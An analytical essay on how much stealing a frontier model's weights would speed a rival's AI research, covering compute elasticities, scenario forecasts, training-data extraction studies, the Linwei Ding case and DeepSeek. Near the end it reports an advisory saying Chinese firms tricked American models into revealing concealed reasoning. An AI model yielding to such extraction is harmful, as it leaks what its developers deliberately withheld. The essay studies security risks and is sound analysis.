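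pace of research = productivity of the model × (research compute)^ε.

The productivity term measures how much research a model produces with a given amount of compute. The exponent ε is the elasticity of the pace of research with respect to compute. If ε = 1, doubling the compute doubles the pace, while if ε = ½, doubling the pace takes four times the compute, which is the example in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026). Gan assumes ε = ½ in both papers and doesn't estimate it from data.

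Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers how fast their work would go with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of the current speed. They lowered this to 40% for researchers at the frontier, whose work needs more chips. If a tenth of the compute gives 40% of the speed, the elasticity of research speed with respect to compute is about 0.4. They call these surveys informal, and six people is a very small sample, so a wide range of values seems reasonable.

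If two developers have the same model, the formula gives the poorer one this share of the richer one's pace:

| Poorer developer's compute | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Three eighths | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| One tenth | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

OpenBrain's compute budget provides a rough check on Gan's figure. Suppose OpenBrain divides its chips well enough that moving a few from experiments to copies would neither speed up nor slow down its research. The elasticities of research speed with respect to copies and experiments would then be in the same ratio as the compute OpenBrain gives them, 6 to 25. If the elasticity for experiments is 0.4, the elasticity for copies is about 0.1, and the two add up to about 0.5. Halving the number of copies would then slow the thief's research by about 7%, and halving its experiments would slow it by about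 24%.

Another part of Gan's model suggests that a stolen model would help a thief much less. In it, a follower starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, or 4.4 months if it has the leader's compute. Gan took the lag and the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's estimates and adjusted the follower's own research speed to fit them. With a model as good as the leader's, the follower then does research at about 13% of the leader's pace and gets most of its early progress from the leader's methods as they spread. If 13% is closer to the truth than 71%, an equal model does little for a state that has to do its own research. But Gan offers the numbers as an illustration, and they describe a follower that hasn't stolen anything.

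### Whether compute explains DeepCent's lower multiplier

In August 2027 of the scenario, DeepCent has a multiplier of 10 and OpenBrain has 25. *AI 2027* attributes DeepCent's slower pace mainly to its compute deficit. With an equally good model and half the compute, DeepCent would move at 50% of OpenBrain's pace if the elasticity of research speed to compute were 1, and at 71% if it were 0.5. Its multiplier is only 40% of OpenBrain's. For half the compute to explain that gap, the elasticity would have to be about 1.3, meaning that doubling the chips would more than double the speed of research.

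Using the multipliers this way is also a problem because each one is relative to the developer's own pace without AI. The compute term appears in both the aided and unaided pace, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. A developer with half the chips and the same model should have the same multiplier. On this reading, apart from American sabotage, which Dean estimates slows DeepCent by 10% that month, the whole difference between 10 and 25 comes from OpenBrain's newer model and how well each side uses what it has.

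DeepCent's real pace would then be lower than its multiplier suggests. At an elasticity of one half, its unaided research runs at 0.71 times OpenBrain's unaided speed. Its aided research runs at 10 × 0.71, or about 7 times that speed, while OpenBrain's runs at 25 times. DeepCent therefore moves at 28% of OpenBrain's pace, well below the 50% in the scenario.

Compute can still affect the multiplier if chips matter more once AI does the work. Human researchers spend much of their time thinking and writing code, so losing half their chips slows them less. When copies of a model think and code at 30 times human speed, they spend nearly all the remaining time waiting for experiments. Suppose the elasticity is 0.4 for people and rises to 1 for AI researchers. Halving the compute then reduces the multiplier to 0.5^0.6, or about 66%, of its original value, which takes OpenBrain's 25 down to about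 16. The rest of the drop to 10 would have to come from the older model. With three eighths of OpenBrain's compute, which the scenario's footnote implies, the 25 falls to about 14, and compute explains more than half of the drop to 10.

The scenario's explanation can be right, but only if the thief has far less compute than OpenBrain and its research slows nearly in proportion. Otherwise, OpenBrain's newer model matters more than the compute gap.

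### Four months of research after the theft

A simple example shows how a theft can help the thief a great deal and still leave it falling behind. Suppose that the thief would have a multiplier of 1.5 without the stolen model and gets 4 with it, while the victim has 5. These are close to Dean's figures for DeepCent and OpenBrain between December 2026 and April 2027. Over four months,

- the thief without the stolen model makes 1.5 × 4 = 6 months of ordinary progress,
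- the thief with it makes 4 × 4 = 16 months,
- the victim makes 5 × 4 = 20 months.

The theft adds 10 months to the thief's progress. The victim's lead still grows by 4 months, but it would have grown by 14 without the theft.

This assumes both sides make the same progress in a month of unaided research, which is wrong if the thief has fewer chips. The next table measures everything in months of the victim's unaided research and assumes the thief has half the victim's compute.

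| | Thief without theft | Thief with theft | Victim | Added by the theft | Victim pulls away by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal compute | 6 | 16 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Half the compute, ε = 0.5 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 20 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| Half the compute, ε = 1 | 3 | 8 | 20 | 5 | 12 |

At five times the ordinary speed, the victim needs less than two months to do 8.7 months of research.

The example also assumes that every multiplier stays constant for the whole four months and that the stolen model works at full strength from the first day. In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 2 to 5 over this period and DeepCent's from 1.5 to 4. If they rise at a steady percentage rate, OpenBrain makes about 13 months of progress and DeepCent about 10, compared with 6 if DeepCent had stayed at 1.5. The theft then adds about 4 months at equal compute, and about 3 at half the compute with an elasticity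 of one half. DeepCent's own models would probably have improved a little without the theft, so the true gain is smaller still. All of these figures cover only algorithmic research.

A gain of 3 months of research in four calendar months is much less than you would expect from the jump from 1.5 to 4. It would still raise the thief's output by about 70%, more than most companies could achieve by hiring.

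### Measuring how well models choose experiments

If experiments are the bottleneck, a thief gains most from a model that needs few of them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this in October. They wrote eight open-ended research tasks, including choosing training data and fitting a model to human preferences, and kept the details secret so that no model could have learned the answers. In each task, the model under test reads the instructions, designs an experiment, studies the results and designs the next one. A separate agent, the same one in every run, writes the experiment's code, using a single H100. The run ends after 40 hours of chip time or five days.

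Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task under the same limits and with the same coding agent, and the best attempt became the human baseline. A model scores 2 if it needs half as much chip time as that baseline to reach the same result.

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), the best of the 20 models tested. The leading models' score doubled every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. The interval is wide mostly because there were so few tasks and results on them differed enormously. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any one model's score.

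The result supports the idea that a thief who steals the weights also gets the multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn gave Opus 5.5 an unfamiliar problem and none of Anthropic's code, internal documents or records of past experiments. A thief's researchers would use a stolen model in much the same conditions, and it would still be skilled at choosing experiments.

Given the three-month doubling, using a model three months older halves the number of useful experiments a developer can run, as does having half the chips. A thief with both disadvantages has a quarter of the victim's effective compute for experiments and, at an elasticity of one half, progresses at half the pace. A thief with half the chips could keep pace only if its model were three months newer than the victim's. These estimates assume that the trend continues and that a model's age affects nothing else. They also treat time saved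 on one chip as equivalent to having more chips, which is not quite right because a longer run gives a researcher more chances to learn from results.

A thief might need fewer experiments if the model thought more between them. When Jaffe and Sherburn had the older Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for results, it used chip time about 1.4 times as efficiently but cost 53% more. The interval for that gain is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no gain. If the effect is real, a thief with many copies of the model but few chips for experiments would have a good reason to do the same.

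Real research is harder than these tasks in ways that could hurt a thief. Every task comes with a quick, reliable score, while a developer has to build such measures for itself. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's result fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop, but a thief who took the weights without the developer's internal tests would be closer to working with the scoring method hidden than with it available.

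The models were also better at refining known methods than at finding new ones. Among 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified with another model's help, none contained a component new to the literature, and neither did the human experts' submissions. The models were worse than the best experts at telling real improvements from chance. Those experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

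*TasteVal* doesn't test the choice of which problems to work on. Anthropic comes closer with a test in which a model picks the better of two proposals for AI safety research, and its pick is compared with the preference of experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. The test has only 92 pairs of proposals, and agreeing with experts doesn't make a choice right, but the gap between the model and human researchers suggests that a thief would still want good people to decide what the stolen model works on.

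Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Project's current forecasting model to estimate the chance that better research taste alone could make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. The chance was 51% with Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026 and 88% with the *TasteVal* trend. This acceleration wouldn't depend on buying more chips, so a thief with a limited supply could have it too if it managed to keep improving the stolen model. Jaffe and Sherburn call the calculation a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the choice of problems improves as quickly as the choice of experiments, which nobody has shown.

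### From faster work to faster research

Most evidence from inside the companies is about how much work the models do. The finding that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's model development in August doesn't translate directly into a speed-up. If those tasks had previously taken 26% of the time and now took none, development would be about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because people also used Claude on most of the remaining work, or lower, because supervising Claude takes time.

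METR's conclusion that Anthropic develops its systems about twice as fast as it did a year ago is a closer measure of how much a stolen model would speed up a thief. But some of that speedup may come from added staff and chips, which a thief would not get with the weights. A multiplier somewhat below 2 would fit both METR's conclusion and Kokotajlo's August estimate for software engineers.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity among programmers outside the AI companies by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match either. Publishing software differs from AI research, and a research team can use code that it never releases. Still, the pattern is what Amdahl's law predicts, because code became much easier to write but people still had to decide what to build, test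 it and make it work with everything else. A thief who measured a stolen model's value by the amount of code it wrote would badly overestimate that value.

### How many chips a Chinese developer has

DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute because the Chinese government has merged the country's AI companies. In his compute forecast, Dean estimates that Chinese companies used about 14% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024, or about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. Only about a fifth of that went to developing advanced general AI. He projects that by the end of 2027, 90% of China's compute will go to that purpose, giving the national project 12% of the world total, compared with 20% for the leading American company.

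Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's total AI compute tripled in 2025. Dean had expected it to slightly more than double, from 8.5 million H100 equivalents to 18 million. If China kept its share, Chinese developers ended the year with about three times as much compute to run a stolen model on as they had at the start.

The companies with the models most worth stealing have grown faster still. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Dean had forecast $40 billion for the leading company. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute is growing faster than the industry's as a whole. A Chinese developer with a constant share of the world's chips is therefore falling further behind both companies, which matters because the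 formula compares the thief's compute with the victim's.

Without a merger, which hadn't happened by August 2026, the thief might be one company with a tenth of its victim's compute. At an elasticity of one half, it would do research at 32% of the victim's pace if both used the same model. Suppose the stolen model multiplied the thief's research speed by 3, as Agent-2 did for OpenBrain. The thief would then do research at 0.95 times the speed the victim had without any AI. That is triple the thief's own speed without AI, but the victim would still be about three times as fast as the thief.

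Part of China's compute is outside China. Of the 14% in Dean's estimate, the four largest Chinese technology companies owned about 9 percentage points. Most of the rest came from chips that Chinese companies rented in other countries, especially Malaysia and Singapore, or that smugglers brought into China from there. Renting let the companies use Nvidia chips that they couldn't legally import.

A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If Chinese developers lost a third of their compute, the formula implies that their pace would fall to 82% of its previous level with an elasticity of one half, or 67% with an elasticity of one. Some companies may rely on rented chips for much more than a third of their compute. The Business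 Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips.

Rented chips were probably never as useful for running a stolen model as these totals suggest. A government that had secretly taken an American company's best model would be running it on someone else's machines abroad, where the owner or an American agency might notice. The 2026 rule may therefore do more to slow the training that Chinese companies do openly than to stop China from using a stolen model. It would still leave fewer chips in China free to run one, because companies that lose their rented chips will want to move their ordinary work home.

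A shortage of chips may be less of an obstacle to training than these figures suggest. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that most of the growth in what models can do in recent years has come from algorithmic progress, and that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude have typically been too high. Most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. On Dean's assumptions about how fast an H100 works in practice, about 32,000 of these chips could perform that many operations in three months. That is less than 3% of what Chinese companies were already using at the end of 2024. In the scenario, Agent-2's training run is 200 times as large as one of 10^26 operations.

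A thief may therefore have enough compute to train the stolen model's successor, but not enough for the experiments that show how to train it. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, whereas Dean had assumed that 40% of the company's compute that year went to training runs and 4% to experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A thief with half the victim's chips could train the next model almost as soon as the victim if it already knew the method, but could run only half as many experiments if it had to discover the method itself.

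## Whether the stolen model would bring its developer's methods with it

The developer's know-how could reach the thief in four ways, and the forecasts depend on different ones.

| How the methods reach the thief | Forecasts that rely on it |
|---|---|
| The model remembers them from internal code or documents in its training data | Veld's scenario, at least in part |
| The thief reads the model's design from the weights | None of the three main ones |
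| The model is skilled enough to work them out again | Situational Awareness, and perhaps Veld's scenario |
| Spies, new hires or stolen code bring them separately | *AI 2027*, and Situational Awareness for the years before AGI |

*AI 2027* assumes that Chinese intelligence has followed OpenBrain's secrets for years before the theft and has occasionally stolen code, since code is much easier to take than weights and the loss is harder to detect. DeepCent therefore already knows a good deal about OpenBrain's methods when it gets Agent-2, so its progress is a poor guide to how a thief with only the weights would do.

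Veld leaves open whether Agent-4 remembers OpenBrain's methods or reasons its way to them. The difference matters because a thief can use a correctly remembered method immediately, but has to pay for experiments to rediscover one.

### What the weights show by themselves

A weights file consists of large tables of numbers. The number and dimensions of the tables show how many layers the model has, how wide they are, and whether the model divides its work among specialised sub-networks, a design called mixture of experts. A thief also needs a program to run the model, and that program specifies the design. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore note that weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

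They sort methods into those for training a model, those for improving it afterwards and those for running it. They don't rate how visible each method is in the weights, so the last column below is an inference from what a weights file contains.

| Stage | Method | What a thief could read from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Network design | Most of it |
| Training | Training algorithms, ways of cleaning data | Very little |
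| Training | Scaling laws, which predict how performance grows with size, data and compute | The size the developer chose, but not the law behind the choice |
| Improving | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | The resulting behaviour and traces of the training data |
| Running | Compressing the model | The result, if the stolen copy is a compressed one |
| Running | Software that lets the model act as an agent | Almost nothing |

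The two breakthroughs behind Agent-3 in *AI 2027* would differ in the same way. A thief who had Agent-3 and the program that runs it could see the connection that passes internal calculations back to the model's early layers. But the thief couldn't see how OpenBrain had repeatedly trained the model on its own best work, because that training would only have improved the values of the model's weights.

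### What a model remembers of its training

A model learns from the text and tasks in its training data, and being trained doesn't by itself teach it how its developer trained it. A setting such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, appears in that data only if the developer included code or documents that mention it.

A developer has some reason to train a model on its own methods, because staff would have less to explain to an assistant already trained on the company's code. But a model trained on secrets may repeat them to staff, or to customers after its release. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants and research systems with broad access could show employees information from projects they aren't cleared for. A developer has less reason to keep its secrets out of an internal research model than out of a public product,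 because customers never use the internal model. The developer could also let the model look up documents while it works, without training it on them. A thief who took only the weights would then get none of that material.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain could unintentionally train its secrets into Agent-2's weights. Agent-2's continual training includes many research tasks, and if those tasks use OpenBrain's own code and methods, the model would gradually learn some of both.

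A model may still be unable to reproduce what it was trained on. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that language models memorise portions of their training data but far from all of it. Larger models memorise more, and models memorise repeated text more, according to a summary of earlier work in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Researchers have reconstructed some copyrighted books almost completely from open-weight models. A popular book probably appears in the training data many times, whole or in quotations, whereas a memo about a failed experiment may appear once. Core training code probably appears many times, as a popular book does, because a company copies and edits it for years.

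Most studies of memorisation look for exact or nearly exact copies, which is too strict a test for know-how. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, looked for text with the same meaning. They used OLMo 2, whose developer has published its training data, so they could compare the model's output with that data. They generated a million pieces of text with the 13-billion-parameter version and searched for the closest match to each among 939,000 examples from a later stage of its training, in which it learned to follow instructions and solve problems. Another model scored how close each pair was in meaning, and they counted a piece as memorised if its pair scored at least 0.95.

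OLMo 2 produced a multiple-choice arithmetic question with the same sum and working as the original but different wrong answers. The pair scored 0.986 for meaning and 0.699 on a letter-by-letter comparison, where the usual threshold is 0.9. Barbero and colleagues estimate that comparing letters would have missed at least nine tenths of the material they could recover. Another model they trained on recovered data achieved a meaningful part of the original model's performance. Their method needs more control over the model than a company's customers normally have, but a thief with the weights would have that control.

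A model can produce such matches even for text it wasn't trained on. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives the example of ChatGPT reproducing both a *Star Trek* quotation, which was probably in its training data, and a piece of original prose, which wasn't. Researchers therefore need to check how often a model closely matches text outside its training data. This is especially important for a test based on meaning, because arithmetic exercises are often alike.

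For a thief who wants training data, it hardly matters whether the model reproduces an exercise from its training or generates an equally good one. A thief who wants methods will find the model's output harder to check, because testing whether a certain mixture of data works best takes a training run, while anyone can check the answer to a sum.

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, compared the weights of small models before and after extra training, and used the difference to look for public text that would have a similar effect. The table shows how accurately GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) sorted texts after training on 1,000 passages of Wikipedia. The last column shows how far the chosen passages closed the gap in accuracy between random passages and the real data.

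| Task | Random passages | Passages chosen using the weights | Real training data | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news into 4 topics | 66% | 80% | 88% | 64% |
| Sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 types | 40% | 60% | 88% | 41% |
| Telling good film reviews from bad | 55% | 64% | 81% | 33% |

Their summary gives the news result, which is the best of the three. They also tested models that learned to predict web pages. The method clearly beat the alternatives with 3 billion parameters, but with 1 billion it barely beat simply keeping the most predictable text (2.61 against 2.63 on a measure of prediction error).

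Morris and colleagues needed the model from before the extra training and some details of how that training worked. The thief in *AI 2027* takes a single version of Agent-2, so to use their method it would also have to steal an earlier one.

Both studies recover training examples, or substitutes for them. A training recipe also includes the settings, the order of the steps and the reasons for choosing them, and neither study tested whether those could be recovered. A model could reproduce thousands of training examples and still contain no information about why its developer chose them or what the developer had tried before.

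### Whether the model could work the methods out again

In Aschenbrenner's scenario, a thief wouldn't need the stolen model to have memorized its developer's methods, because an automated researcher could rediscover them. *AI 2027* illustrates how this might happen, because DeepCent has stolen Agent-2, the same model that helps OpenBrain make the two breakthroughs behind Agent-3.

Both breakthroughs build on existing ideas. *AI 2027* cites a 2024 Meta paper that tried passing a model's internal calculations back to it, and notes that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, learned by a version of the other method. It speculates that AI companies hadn't adopted Meta's idea because it made training less efficient and brought only a small gain. If so, OpenBrain's secret would be how to make the idea worthwhile, and DeepCent could start trying to work that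 out as soon as it had Agent-2 running.

It is less clear that a model could find an idea that nobody has published. In *TasteVal*, neither the AI models nor the human experts found anything new to the literature, though they had little time and only one chip for each task. A stolen model with more time and many more chips might do better. Most of a developer's secrets are also probably refinements of published ideas, and the models were good at making such refinements.

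Even a very good model would have to test its ideas. If only one of 20 promising ideas works and the thief tests them one at a time in random order, finding it takes 10.5 tests on average. If the stolen model can correctly rule out half of the ideas, the average falls to 5.5. If a spy names the right idea, the thief needs only one test. A thief with half the victim's chips might take twice as long to run each test, so the tip would save even more time. A list of the developer's failed experiments would save almost as much, because the thief could skip everything on it.

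Some methods work in small experiments but fail in a full-sized training run. A thief who is short of chips can do few such runs, and the stolen model can't replace the experience of doing them. The research before a final run can also cost far more than the run itself. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training of its V3 model, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs. They cite analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. That hardware served other projects too, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a company that already has the methods avoids much of the cost of the earlier research.

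Other parts of the work would be easier to replace. A custom training system can have tens of thousands of lines of code, and writing code is the strongest skill of a model like Agent-2. The stolen model could also write training data for its successor, as Agent-2 does for OpenBrain. OpenBrain's recordings of people solving long tasks would be harder to recreate.

### How methods leak without the model

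A spy or a talkative employee can supply the information that is most expensive to rediscover. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists in AI and security and catalogued 44 kinds of attack that could expose a developer's methods. Most of these could also be used to steal weights. The six they added include getting information from former employees, drawing it out of people in conversation and reading it over someone's shoulder, none of which would work for stealing a file of several terabytes.

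The specialists thought even amateurs could carry out several of the attacks, because these attacks rely on the victim's mistakes, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. They worried most about people who accidentally give secrets away in casual conversation or conference talks. These are expert judgements, so they don't show how often such leaks happen.

Even very valuable methods can be easy to steal. The attention mechanism, the core of the transformer design used in most language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A company can limit the damage by telling employees only what their jobs require. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think protecting methods against leading intelligence agencies would take isolated offices, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. They expect these measures to interfere with research more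 than protecting weights would.

How long a stolen method stays valuable depends on when others discover it and when a better one replaces it. The advantage might last for weeks or years.

### The Linwei Ding case

A theft from Google shows that secrets can be worth little to someone who can't use them. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at the company, copied more than 14,000 files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to the prosecution's account in Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). During this time he became chief technology officer of a Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded another. He told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputers. Google found out about his company in December 2023, after he promoted it at a Chinese technology conference.

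Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the files covered chip designs and the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. They were therefore more useful for building a supercomputer than for deciding how to train a model on it. The government said 105 of the documents contained trade secrets. The defence replied that Google's patents had already made much of the technology public, according to Bloomberg Government.

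In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding of trade-secret theft and economic espionage (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). In August, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage ones because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In a memo described in MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), Ding's lawyers cited Chhabria's finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get the company going.

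Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The American government took the case more seriously. In October it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to Ding (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

Ding seems to have gained almost nothing from the secrets except a better pitch to investors. His lawyer argued at trial that each document was like one piece of a complex puzzle, and that the value came from the billions of dollars Google had spent on infrastructure. The defence had an interest in saying so, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also think that a stolen method is little use to someone without the compute, data and engineers to apply it. A large Chinese developer with all three might have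 got much more out of the same files.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wrote that Ding's arrest probably revealed only a small part of a larger problem. The case supports his view that defences were weak, since one employee could remove thousands of files over a year without losing his job. It is much weaker evidence that the Chinese state was behind such thefts.

### Whether leaks explain DeepSeek's reasoning model

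In June 2024, Aschenbrenner also expected American developers to get past the shortage of internet text by using reinforcement learning and AI-written data, much as AlphaGo had improved by playing against itself. He thought that unless these breakthroughs leaked, China would be stuck once its developers ran out of text.

OpenAI presented a breakthrough of this kind that September with a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, but it did not publish the method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model about ten weeks later. In January 2025 it published the finished model, R1, with its weights and a paper on how it was trained. This was seven months after Aschenbrenner predicted that the secrets would leak within 12 to 24 months.

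DeepSeek's paper describes a simple method. The company gave its base model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming tasks, and rewarded it for getting them right. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, this raised the score of an experimental version called R1-Zero from 15.6% to 71.0%. For R1 itself, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand worked examples, partly to make its reasoning easier to read. R1 scored 79.8%, about the same as o1.

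The timing is compatible with a leak, and American companies' security was weak enough to allow one. But DeepSeek already had most of what it needed. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI presented o1, it published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1. Its R1 paper also describes failed attempts to score each reasoning step separately and to search through many possible next steps. A team that had OpenAI's method would have had less reason to try these approaches, though DeepSeek could have tried them before a leak.

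DeepSeek could also learn a lot from what OpenAI had made public. The release of o1 showed every competitor that training of this kind works, much as if OpenAI had told them which of 20 ideas was the right one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues themselves use the concept of reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. The press had been reporting rumours about OpenAI's work on reasoning since November 2023.

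How much distillation helped DeepSeek is harder to assess. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. Those outputs may have improved DeepSeek's base model, but they would not easily have transferred o1's hidden reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without any worked examples. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success partly to "distillation from reasoning models", citing DeepSeek's R1 paper. That paper describes distilling R1 into smaller models, so it isn't evidence that DeepSeek copied from OpenAI.

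The best-supported explanation is that DeepSeek found the method largely by itself, knowing from o1 that it was worth looking for. Other researchers soon used a similar method to train Open-Reasoner-Zero, one of the open models that Barbero and colleagues studied, so the published description doesn't seem to have left out anything essential. Leaks may have helped DeepSeek in ways nobody has discovered, or helped other Chinese companies. But the case counts against Aschenbrenner's view that China would be stuck without American secrets.

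The same reasoning applies less well to a model that its developer never releases, because competitors don't learn what it can do or that it was made with a new method. If OpenAI had kept o1 in-house, DeepSeek might have waited longer before committing its chips to the same approach. A thief would learn more from an unreleased model than the public learned from o1, because the thief could test it without limit and read all of its reasoning, as long as the model still reasoned in words. The thief would then know that a better method existed and what it could produce, and would only have to work out the procedure.

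## What a rival can get without stealing, and how long a stolen model stays ahead

A thief gains only the stolen model's lead over the best model it would otherwise have used, minus the time needed to get the stolen model working. In 2026 a Chinese developer can use its own models or anyone's open-weight models. It can also rent American models through intermediaries or train on those models' outputs.

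### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best released American ones. The longest series comes from Epoch AI, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one index. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's general capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting every score at once makes it possible to compare models that took different tests.

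On this index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14. It also found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were four months behind on average in the first months of 2026. Four months may be too low, because Epoch AI also gives the gap as eight points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

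Government testers use their own benchmarks. In spring 2026, CAISI, the American government's centre for evaluating AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched an Anthropic model from February. UK AISI, the British counterpart, found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

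Then the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, prompting headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The blogger scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) showed how much the answer depends on the method.

| Method | Kimi K3's gap in months |
|---|---|
| Nearest American models on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Nearest American models on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
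| Long-run trends on Epoch AI's index | 6.1 |

Artificial Analysis gives 58% of the weight in its index to agent tasks and short coding problems, so scaling01 treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. Epoch AI's index is the better guide to general ability, though scaling01 had only a preliminary score for Kimi K3. In October, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, cited newer Epoch scores of 163 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3. Both are about three points higher than the scores scaling01 used, so the gap between the models hardly changed.

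Reports that the gap between top American and Chinese models has almost vanished usually measure it in benchmark scores rather than time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the gap has "closed almost completely", and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3%. But near the top of a benchmark, where the hardest questions remain, a gain of a few per cent can take months.

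The gap also varies by field. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. But scaling01 found that Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips, which helps researchers run experiments. A Chinese developer would gain little by stealing a model for that job.

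The gap may be about to widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. That is a forecast, and six months is a reasonable middle figure for the gap in 2026.

### How much Chinese developers owe to distillation

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the agencies, the companies buy access through resellers called transfer stations, which hide who is using the models, and trick the models into revealing reasoning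 that American developers conceal. The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, and say it makes development much faster and cheaper.

Some of the agencies' details don't fit together. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. By Epoch AI's dates, at least eight of those models came out after R1, which was released in January 2025, and three came out only in August or September. DeepSeek updated both V3 and R1 during 2025, so the agencies may mean the later versions, but that wouldn't explain how DeepSeek made the original R1. The agencies also say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so this data probably helped only in the last weeks of training.

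In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. The committees had classified briefings, but they also drew on the agencies' advisory, so their finding is not fully independent.

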